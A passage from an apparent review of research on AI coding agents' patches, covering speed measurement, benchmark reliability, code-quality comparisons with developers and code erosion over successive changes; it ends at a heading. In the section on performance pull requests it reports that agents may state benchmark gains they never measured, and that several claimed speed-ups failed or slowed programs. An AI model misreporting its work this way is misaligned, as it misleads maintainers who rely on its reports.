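Earlier work on code speed judged differences by the relative standard deviation (RSD). Let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be the average costs of an issue's $k$ patches, each taken over five processes, and let $M$ be the mean of these averages. Then

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{s}{M}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(m_1 - M)^2 + \dots + (m_k - M)^2}{k-1}$$

The relative standard deviation (RSD) of the patches' averages shows how far apart the patches are, but it ignores how much each patch's own measurements vary. Suppose two patches average 100 and 101 units, and each patch's five readings lie within 0.1 of its average. The difference is almost certainly real. Two other patches average 100 and 110, but their readings are scattered between 80 and 130, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The RSD is 0.7% for the first pair and 6.7% for the second, so any cut-off between these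 values would discard the first pair and keep the second.

Peng and colleagues compared the patches' speeds using Welch's analysis of variance, which compares the gap between the patches with the scatter of each patch's readings. Unlike the ordinary analysis of variance, it doesn't assume that the readings are equally scattered for every patch. They counted a difference as real when the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the patches were equally fast, was below 5%. They applied the test to the logarithms of the readings so that it compares ratios rather than absolute amounts.

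Welch's test can detect small differences between patches. For one issue in xarray, a Python library for labelled data, the five patches had an RSD of only 0.075%, but the test still found a difference (p = 0.002). The patches followed two designs. When the researchers compared them in pairs, all six pairs with different designs differed measurably, and none of the four pairs with the same design did.

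### How much the patches differed

Patches differed measurably on 110 of the 262 issues (42%) by instruction count and on 91 (35%) by time. Chance alone would produce about 13 such results, so most of these differences are real. Most are also far too small to matter, as the median relative standard deviation (RSD) across all 262 issues was 0.21% by instruction count and 0.59% by time.

The mean was much higher, at 3.1% by instruction count, because a few issues had very large spreads. The largest was 133%, which is possible only if the slowest patch's average was at least eight times the fastest's. (One issue with a large spread turned out to be noise, which came from randomness in the test itself.)

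These percentages understate the differences in the patched code. Each test run also prepares data and checks the result, which normally takes the same number of instructions with every patch. If the patched function accounts for 1% of the instructions, a patch that doubles the function's instruction count raises the total by only 1%.

### Three repairs of one bug in astropy

Astropy, a library for astronomers, has a function called `minversion` that checks whether an installed package is recent enough. It used to compare version numbers with a parser from `pkg_resources`, a large dependency that is slow to load. The developers switched to a lighter parser, `LooseVersion`, which cut the time to import astropy from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. In the same change, they deleted a line that trimmed version numbers to their leading digits, because a quick check suggested it was no longer necessary. Without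 that line, the function crashed when it compared "0.12.2" with "0.12dev", because `LooseVersion` can't compare the number 2 with the word "dev".

The developers fixed the crash by restoring the trimming. The fail-to-pass test adds "0.12dev" to a list of versions that the function must accept. All four models passed it, with three kinds of repair between them, shown here in simplified form:

```python
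# Developers and DeepSeek: trim "0.12dev" to "0.12", use the light parser
version = re.match(expr, version).group(0)
return LooseVersion(have_version) >= LooseVersion(version)

# Claude: try the light parser, fall back on the heavy one
try:
    return LooseVersion(have_version) >= LooseVersion(version)
except TypeError:
    return parse_version(have_version) >= parse_version(version)

# GPT and Qwen: always use the heavy parser
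return parse_version(have_version) >= parse_version(version)
```

| Repair | Instructions (billions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trim, then light parser | 48.8 | 3.97 |
| Light parser, heavy one as fallback | 64.9 | 5.49 |
| Heavy parser only | 103.4 | 9.15 |

The two slower repairs bring back the dependency that the developers had just removed. Tests of behaviour would not detect this, because all three versions give the right answers.

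The extra running time is probably harmless here. A program checks the version of a package a few times at most, so nobody would notice if the check took twice as long. The developers cared about loading time, which the measurements exclude because Python loads `pkg_resources` once, during the warm-up. The timings of the three repairs differ only because the returned dependency also has a slower parser.

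### Do models that solve more issues write slower patches?

To compare models, Peng and colleagues divided the resource use of each model's patch by that of the developers' patch and took the geometric mean of these ratios, so a patch that runs twice as fast cancels out one that runs half as fast. The percentages below cover the 211 issues that all four models solved, except in the last column, which covers all the issues each model solved out of the 262, measured by instruction count.

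| Model | Resolved, of 339 | Instructions, % of developers' | Time, % of developers' | Cheaper / costlier / identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 296 | 99.33 | 99.33 | 84 / 86 / 82 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 282 | 100.71 | 100.71 | 78 / 80 / 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 278 | 98.93 | 99.01 | 95 / 78 / 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 276 | 99.07 | 98.97 | 100 / 83 / 57 |

The paper's introduction gives larger gaps, such as 97.53% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those cover only the issues on which patches differed measurably.

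Peng and colleagues conclude that resolved rate and patch speed are independent, and also that they rank the models in nearly reverse order. These are different claims, since a reversed order would mean that models with higher resolved rates write slower code. The evidence for a reversal is thin. The two rankings disagree on four of the six pairs of models when speed is measured by instruction count, and on five when it is measured by time. Two unrelated rankings of four models would disagree on at least four pairs 37.5% of the time, and on at least five about 17% of the time.

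The gaps between ranked models are also small. The second-best model by resolved rate resolved only six more of the 339 issues than the worst. A single patch that is twice as slow as the developers' moves an average over 211 issues by a third of a percentage point, and an eightfold difference would move it by a full point. The astropy issue alone raised the averages of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen by about 0.35 points, which is nearly the whole gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's patches were faster than the developers' on 95 issues and slower on 78, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

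The paper also ranks the models by how often each wrote the fastest patch. DeepSeek leads with 26.3% and Claude comes last with 15.0%, behind the developers' 18.7%. But when several of them submit the same fastest patch, they share the credit, so a model scores higher partly by writing something different from the others. Claude often had to share because its patches matched the developers' on 82 issues. The data do support the more modest conclusion that, among these four models, a higher resolved rate did not bring faster patches.

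### What a small test leaves out

A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code, often by stopping early with an error, so its running time there is a poor baseline. The method can therefore show whether an agent's fix is slower than a person's, but not whether the fix made the program slower.

The inputs in a unit test are usually tiny. Running the library search's small test repeatedly would not reveal the useless inner loop, because the loop becomes slow only with thousands of matching books. A design that is faster on large inputs can even be slower on small ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran agents' speed improvements at three workload sizes. One patch to a Java library replaced a key-by-key search with a binary search, which halves the range at each step. The new version was 9% slower on the four keys in the patch's own test but 4.8 times faster on 600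 keys.

The filter for disk and network use removed one issue in five, including many from projects that mainly download, read or write data. Django's tests often have to set up a database first, even when the code they test is pure computation. This kind of work often slows web applications, for example when a page sends the database a separate query for every item in a list. The filter would exclude a patch that introduces such a pattern before anyone timed it.

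Instruction counts and elapsed time also don't measure how much memory a program uses. Repeating the same call makes this worse, because a patch that stores the first result and returns it for the next 16,000 calls looks extremely fast. In real use, the inputs vary and the store may keep growing until the program runs out of memory.

### Do people measure speed before they merge?

Projects could catch slow patches by measuring a change's effect on speed before accepting it. Two studies of pull requests suggest that they often skip this measurement, even when the change is meant only to make the program faster.

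Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 such changes, which six commercial agents, including Copilot, Codex and Devin, had opened in public projects up to October 2025. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in just 3% of the changes they rejected. People who could merge their own agent's work merged 209 of these changes within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comments. The owner of an audio-display library took four minutes to merge a change that was supposed to store frequency data for reuse. The new code checks whether it already has the data for the current recording, but it never saves which recording the data belong to, so it recalculates the frequencies every time.

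*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. 82% of the agents' requests and 81% of the people's included some evidence that the change worked. That evidence was mainly an argument from reading the code in 51% of the agents' cases and 39% of the people's, and mainly benchmarks in 46% and 57%. By the second quarter of 2026, the benchmark shares were nearly equal, at 60% for agents and 59% for people. But only about half of the requests with evidence gave any performance figure, or roughly 42% of all requests in each group.

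This is well above the 11% in the other study, partly because the two teams counted different things. Qi and colleagues looked for a test or benchmark among the changed files, while Peng, Calvo and colleagues also accepted a number in the description or discussion. Peng and Calvo's data also run about seven months longer, into a period when agents reported benchmarks more often. A reported number is still weak evidence, because an agent can make up a plausible result without running the benchmark. People and agents seldom mentioned the drawbacks of a speed-up. Of 96 changes that cached data and reported a speed-up, only 17 also reported higher memory use.

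Qi and colleagues checked some of the claims by running the code. Of 30 merged changes,

- 18 made the program at least 5% faster and, if they had claimed a specific gain, achieved it,
- 3 helped less than they had claimed, and
- 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

They also re-ran 23 rejected changes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, and six made the program slower. One of those was described as making a function two to seven times faster, but on 1,000 inputs the new version took two and a half times as long as the old one. Comparing the merged and rejected groups doesn't show whether maintainers can tell good changes from bad, because the team chose and measured the groups differently. The results also don't give rates for agents' work in general, because the merged changes had to be easy to run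 in isolation and an AI agent had to invent the workload for most of the rejected ones.

The tests that came with the merged changes often could not detect a loss of the improvement. In 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too. One test, from a change to the build tool Rsbuild, allows a function 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code already did in 0.04 milliseconds. In 14 of the 30 merged changes, the new code also behaved differently on some inputs in ways the description did not mention. For instance, the binary search in the Java library could miss a key if the program had inserted its keys in descending order.

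### Why speed benchmarks disagree from one machine to the next

Measuring a patch's speed before merging it helps only if the measurement is reliable, and running time is easy to mismeasure. Qi and colleagues describe earlier research in which changing the order in which a program's parts were linked, or the total size of its environment variables, shifted running time enough to turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. Another team, working on rented cloud machines, could detect a 10% slowdown only by running the old and new versions on the same machine in random order.

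The benchmarks GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency test whether agents can make real projects faster, and score the agents against human developers' speed-ups. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the developers' patches still count as speed-ups on other hardware. The team ran all 740 of these patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google had introduced between 2019 and 2025.

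| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the old code in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference patch meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between runs (percentage points) | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

GSO's low figure in the third row is less alarming than it looks, because its rule generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. A patch can miss that threshold on one machine and still be a clear improvement. SWE-Perf has a more serious problem because its median change is only 0.03%. Although its measurements varied less than those of the other two, the slightest disturbance can make a patch look faster or slower.

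Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the workloads. GSO and SWE-fficiency use programs written or generated to stress the slow code, while SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, which barely exercise it. Peng, Hu and colleagues also used unit tests to compare bug fixes. The median spread they found in running time was 0.59%, less than half of SWE-Perf's typical variation between runs, though the two figures measure different things. They detected such small differences by using a single server, reserved cores and thousands of repetitions. A difference of half a per cent might disappear on another machine, so it is a poor basis for ranking models or for a training reward. A patch that takes twice as long is much more likely to remain slower.

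Even with identical measurements, the scoring rule can change which model wins. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent's patch is correct and at least matches the developers' speed-up. SWE-fficiency instead divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the developers' to get a ratio $r_i$, and combines the ratios for all $N$ tasks in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

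An agent that matched the developers on all 498 tasks would score 1. If it matched them on 497 but failed to speed up a program that the developers had made 1,000 times faster, that task would add 1,000 to the sum instead of 1, and the score would drop to $498/1{,}497$, or 0.33. For the eight models that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum. GPT-5 ranked second of the eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues raised the floor in the SWE-fficiency formula from 0.001 to 0.5 so that no single task could dominate the score, six of the eight models changed rank.

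## Is the code in agents' patches of lower quality than people's, and are newer models better?

Static analysis of small bug fixes doesn't clearly show that agents write worse code than people, or that newer models write better code than older ones. But stronger models do better when writing longer pieces of code, and warnings and complexity rise across whole projects after a team starts using an agent.

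### Older and newer models on the same issues

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. The newer model in each pair came out seven to nine months after the older one. All four worked in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench issues, with a prompt that asked only for a fix. The researchers kept the patches that passed the tests and took four measurements:

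- CodeQL scanned the whole repository before and after each patch. The result is the number of new warnings minus the number that disappeared.
- CodeScene, a tool for judging maintainability, gives each file a "Code Health" score, which drops for such things as very long files and complicated functions. The result is the change in whichever edited file came off worst.
- CPU time is the processor time that the benchmark's tests used with the patch in place, averaged over five runs.
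- Peak memory is the most memory the same test runs needed.

Opus 4.6 solved 133 issues and Sonnet 4 solved 108, including 71 that both solved. On those 71, the tests typically used 0.05 seconds more CPU time with Opus's patches than with Sonnet's. Across everything each model solved, the tests used an average of 10.2 seconds with Opus's patches and 17.9 with Sonnet's, but these averages cover different issues. Of the 71 shared issues, 57 come from Django, while half of those that only Opus solved come from SymPy. The issues that only Sonnet solved have slower tests even with the developers' own fix. A small difference in CodeQL warnings was statistically significant across all the issues each model solved (p = 0.039), but it also disappeared when the researchers compared the same issues.

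| Newer model compared with older | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Issues that both solved | 71 | 56 |
| Issues with different CodeQL results | 5 | 4 |
| Issues with different CodeScene results | 10 | 11 |
| Median difference in CPU time | +0.05 s | −0.02 s (not significant) |
| Median difference in peak memory | +2.0% | +0.2% |

Neither static analyzer found a significant difference between the models in either pair. The increases in memory are statistically significant but about as large as the normal variation between runs.

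The CodeQL comparison could not have found a statistically significant difference, because the two models' results differed on too few issues. With $n$ differing issues, the smallest p-value the test can give is $2^{1-n}$, reached when all $n$ favour the same model. That is 0.063 for Claude's five issues and 0.125 for DeepSeek's four, both above the usual limit of 0.05. CodeScene had enough differing issues for a significant result to be possible. For Claude, more of them favoured the newer model, but the margin was too small to rule out chance.

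The models in each pair also differ in more than age. Opus is a higher tier of Claude than Sonnet, and the two DeepSeek models have different designs and reasoning settings. The 50-cent limit on each attempt affects expensive models more than cheap ones and excludes issues that need long work. Matching also leaves out the 62 issues that only Opus 4.6 solved and the 77 that only V3.2 solved, so we can't tell from this study whether the patches that raised the newer models' scores are good.

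### Half of the developers' fixes added warnings

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues ran the same two analyzers on the reference patches, and the tools disagreed about how people compare with agents.

| Patches | Worse according to CodeQL | Worse according to CodeScene |
|---|---|---|
| Four models | 5.3–14.8% | 15.8–26.3% |
| Developers | 50.5% | 19.6% |

The developers' patches made the code worse more than three times as often as the worst model's according to CodeQL, but were in the middle of the range according to CodeScene. Both tools rated most of the agents' patches as neutral (72% to 94%, depending on the model and the tool) and almost none as improvements.

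The developers' figures cover all 194 issues that at least one model solved, so the developers and each model aren't compared on the same issues. For the two newer models, Opus 4.6 and V3.2, this difference can't explain the CodeQL gap. The developers' patches added warnings on 98 of the 194 issues, and each of these models solved 133. Even if the developers' patches added warnings on all 61 issues that a model didn't solve, they would still have added warnings on 37 of the 133 it did solve, or 28%, which is nearly twice the highest rate for any model.

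Patch size is a more likely explanation. On the shared issues, Opus 4.6 changed a median of three lines and Sonnet 4 a median of six, so their patches had few chances to introduce a new warning. For three of the four models, longer patches were more likely to lower the Code Health score, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.48, though only V3.2's longer patches also tended to add CodeQL warnings. A developer who repairs the cause of a bug may need a new class or import, which can set off a rule, whereas an agent that adds one condition near the symptom sets off none, even though its fix may be worse. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues don't compare the lengths of developers' and agents' patches, so we don't know how much of the gap patch size explains.

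When a patch moves a function that already had a warning, CodeQL may also list that warning as both removed and added. The two cancel out in the net count, so moved code alone can't explain why so many developers' patches look worse. But a patch with a net count of zero may still have rewritten a lot of code, or removed a harmless warning and added a serious one.

The warnings also vary in how much they matter. Some of the most frequent in the agents' patches were for files that import each other, classes that inherit the same attribute from two parents, and functions that return a value in some cases and nothing in others. In a large framework like Django, all of these can be deliberate. Experienced maintainers reviewed and merged the developers' patches, and it is hard to believe that half of those patches did harm. The developers' patches and Llama's also differed little in their number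 of security warnings, although they did differ in confirmed vulnerabilities. Raw warning counts are therefore a poor way to compare agents with people. CodeScene's result is more believable, and it shows no clear difference between agents and people on these small fixes.

### Stronger models and longer code

Kadam found a much clearer trend in late 2026 across thirteen current models, which wrote whole functions and small programs instead of patches. Kadam measured capability by the share of programming-contest problems each model solved, using only contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. The table shows four of the thirteen models.

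| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Security warnings per 1,000 lines | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 3.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 4.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 5.1 | 79.4 |

Stronger models wrote cleaner and safer code without being asked, but not faster code. Across all thirteen models, capability had a correlation of −0.96 with maintainability warnings and −0.97 with security warnings, where −1 would put the points exactly on a falling line. Its correlation with the speed score, which is based on the number of processor instructions, was only 0.22.

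A high correlation doesn't mean a large effect. Opus 5.5 solved three times as many contest problems as gpt-oss-120b but drew only about a quarter fewer maintainability warnings per line. The three weakest models in the table also solved far fewer problems than the other ten, which all solved at least 41%. That gap can produce a high correlation even if the other ten hardly differ.

Warning counts are easier to defend here than in the comparison with the developers' patches, because Kadam checked them by rating the readability and maintainability of 440 programs without knowing which model had written them. Programs with more warnings tended to get lower ratings (a rank correlation of −0.81). A language model acting as judge also tended to give higher scores to programs written by more capable models.

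In two tests that attack the generated programs, the correlations between models' capability and security were 0.95 and 0.97. Both tests' security scores count a program only if it works and is secure, so the correlations partly reflect that more capable models write more programs that work.

On repository tasks, Kadam found that agents with higher general coding scores also got better grades for maintainability. General coding scores also correlated with scores on two optimization benchmarks, GSO (0.95) and SWE-fficiency (0.98). Stronger models are evidently better at optimizing code when asked to, but the ordinary tasks behind the speed score above didn't include that instruction.

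The trend across thirteen models is consistent with the lack of improvement on SWE-bench Lite. If Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 differed by about eight warnings per thousand lines, as gpt-oss-120b and Opus 5.5 do, the difference would be 0.05 of a warning in a six-line patch, or about three warnings over all 71 shared issues. A study of that size would probably not detect a difference that small. The real gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 may well be smaller, and the two studies used different analyzers. Neither study found that better models write faster code by default.

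Kadam compared models available at about the same time, so the trend concerns capability, not age. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) follows families of models over time. In every family, the newest models wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first ones did. But in some families, the ability to write working code grew at least as fast as security. Google's models had the largest gain in security but still did not become safer in proportion to their capability.

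Progress also depended on the type of weakness. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's newer models made far fewer errors that let an attacker put a script into a web page, while Qwen's made as many as before. The newest closed models were worse than earlier ones at preventing programs from reading past the end of a block of memory.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a smaller study of program repair, did not find the trend. It tested four small models, whose maintainability and security scores varied little and did not closely follow correctness. Which model ranked first depended on how much weight each quality received. This is weak evidence against the trend, because the four models cover a much narrower range of ability than those Kadam studied.

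### Projects before and after they adopt an agent

Benchmarks leave out what people do with the code, such as reviewing it, rewriting it or asking for much more of it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers assumed a project began using Cursor when a Cursor settings file first appeared in it. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same main language and had a similar history of activity.

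A simple before-and-after comparison would credit Cursor with growth that would have happened anyway. The study therefore uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months. For project $i$ in month $t$, it estimates what an outcome would have been without Cursor:

$$\hat{Y}_{it}(0) = \hat{\mu}_i + \hat{\lambda}_t + \hat{\Gamma}' Z_{it}$$

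Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the project's usual level, $\hat{\lambda}_t$ is whatever affected all projects that month, and $Z_{it}$ holds other facts about the project, such as its number of contributors. He and colleagues fitted this model only to months without Cursor. The effect is the average gap, after adoption, between the real outcomes and the model's predictions. Because outcomes are in logarithms, a gap of 0.348 means an increase of $e^{0.348} - 1$, or 41.6%.

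*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting whole pull requests from agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It separated projects with no sign of having used an AI code editor from those that already used one.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
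| Adopting projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits per month | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Analyzer warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

(Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. "Complexity" is a score for how hard the code is to follow, added up over the whole project.)

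Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain was gone after the second, while the extra warnings and complexity stayed. He et al. estimate that complexity and warnings slow later work, but complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain, far more than it did. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor and gave it up. Projects were still adding more code than expected in months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings.

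Most of the extra warnings came with extra code. In a second model that controlled for each project's size and pace of work, adopting Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. That 9% is the study's best evidence that the code itself was worse, meaning harder to follow than code in similar projects. The rest of the increase came from writing more code, though it still matters to a team that has to maintain the project.

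In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity rose by 42.9% although they added no more code than expected, so more code can't easily explain the rise. But complexity in these projects was already above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents may have caused part of it. This group also had only 73 comparison projects.

Neither study compares AI with unaided people. Developers in the comparison projects may have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. A settings file or a few pull requests also don't show how much of a project's code an agent wrote. The effect on quality was stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor was the cause. The Cursor data end in August 2025 and the agent data in November 2025, so both describe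 tools and models that developers have since replaced.

### How long the flaws stay

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied 302,600 commits (saved changes to a project) from 6,299 public projects. Each commit was attributed to one of five AI tools, for example by listing Claude as co-author. They ran static analyzers on the files before and after each commit and counted a new problem only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

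About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Together they introduced 484,366 problems, an average of 17 or 18 per affected commit. Code smells, such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error, made up 89.3% of the total. Another 6.0% were likely bugs, and 4.7% were potential security problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems and judged 86% to be real.

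The same commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. They introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. The counting rule favours the AI tools, because it counted a problem as fixed if it disappeared from anywhere in the file, but counted a new problem only if it was on a changed line. The study has no matching set of commits by people, so it can't show whether AI commits are worse. It also didn't check whether the commits passed their projects' tests.

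At the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems that the researchers could track were still there.

| Age of the problem | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The flat figures suggest that most problems disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay. If developers were steadily fixing old problems, fewer of the oldest should remain. However, each row covers different commits, written with different versions of the tools. A problem can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason.

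In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that ignored any error while loading a file, and the project fixed it within hours. In Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, Devin passed an undefined variable, `cache`, so the function crashed whenever it was called. That fix took 42 days. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, requests a web page without a time limit, so the program can wait forever if the server never responds. That line was still in the project when the study ended.

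## Do agents' patches make later changes harder?

Agents complete fewer tasks when they build on their own earlier code than when they build on the developers' code. Most of that loss comes from earlier changes that were already wrong. It is less clear whether code that passes its tests also makes later changes harder. Of the two studies that tested this directly, one found no harm to the next agent, and the other found a loss of about five percentage points.

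### Technical debt

Programmers call the extra work a shortcut causes later "technical debt". Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 conference report, which *Managing Technical Debt* quotes: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." In an example from *Technical Debt* (2019), a feature would take four days to add to a well-organised program but takes six because the existing modules are confusing. The two extra days are the interest on the debt, and the team may lose time again when it next changes that part of the program.

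The copied helper function in the library patch is a small debt of this kind. SWE-bench can't measure how much harder it makes later changes, because every task starts from code that human developers wrote and merged, and nobody has to work with the agent's patch after the tests have run.

A benchmark can show whether an agent's patches make later changes harder only if it keeps the agent's code and sets another task on top of it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 large requests, such as moving a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. The rate could be this low even if earlier patches had no effect on later steps, because the average chain has about eight steps, and an agent with a constant 81% chance of passing each step would also complete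 about 18.5% of eight-step chains. To isolate the effect of the earlier code, researchers have to measure that code directly or run the same task on different code.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured the code. ("Slop" is slang for careless, padded AI output.) They wrote 36 programming problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from nothing. At each later one, it starts a fresh session with its own existing code and a new specification, which describes what the program must do but not how to organise it. (These figures come from the May 2026 revision, which differs in size and scores from the version of March.)

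One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ has a "mass"

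$$m(f) = C(f)\,\sqrt{L(f)}$$

where $L(f)$ is its number of lines and $C(f)$ is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it (roughly the number of branching points plus one). Then

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,C(f) > 10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$$

Suppose a program has a main function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four helper functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The main function's mass is $16 \times 10 = 160$ and each helper's is $4 \times 5 = 20$, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. An agent now adds a feature that needs 21 lines and four branching points. If it puts them in the main function, that function's mass rises to $20 \times 11 = 220$ and erosion rises to 220/300, or 73%. If it instead puts the feature in a separate function of 25 lines with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 160/265, or 60%.

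The agents mostly did the first of these. Across the 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and seven times the complexity. Opus had replaced the library call with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`.

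Most of the programs also failed some of their tests. No model completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if tests from earlier checkpoints are excluded. The decline was therefore measured in agents' code in general, not specifically in code that passes its tests.

### Compared with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed both measures for 473 public Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each project's history.

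| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The difference in erosion is the most convincing. Erosion rose in just over half of the human projects, which is about what chance would produce, and little-known hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones. The evidence on verbosity is weaker. Verbosity also rose in most human projects, and the 137 patterns were designed to catch agents' wasteful habits, so they may miss human ones. Duplication can also be deliberate. The `transformers` library, which gives each AI model its own file, is as verbose as the average agent's program.

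The growth rates for agents and humans are hard to compare because their steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, which can change the percentages a lot. A human step covers the changes between two sampled commits, often in a large project where a single change has little effect on the total.

### Asking for cleaner code

The instructions in these runs asked only for a program that meets the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid faults such as giant functions, unnecessary checks and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then tidy it up.

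| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
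| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's programs were less eroded and only slightly more verbose than the average human project. But the prompts mainly improved the starting point, and quality then usually declined about as fast as without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Both prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%, and the share of checkpoints passed fell in five of the six comparisons. GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and 29 without it. Since one early mistake can make every later checkpoint of a problem fail, a few unlucky errors could account for much of that drop.

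The benchmark gives little evidence that cleaner code makes the next change easier. The correlation between a program's erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502 respectively. The last checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much as the first, but the programs had also grown.

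### The same task on two histories

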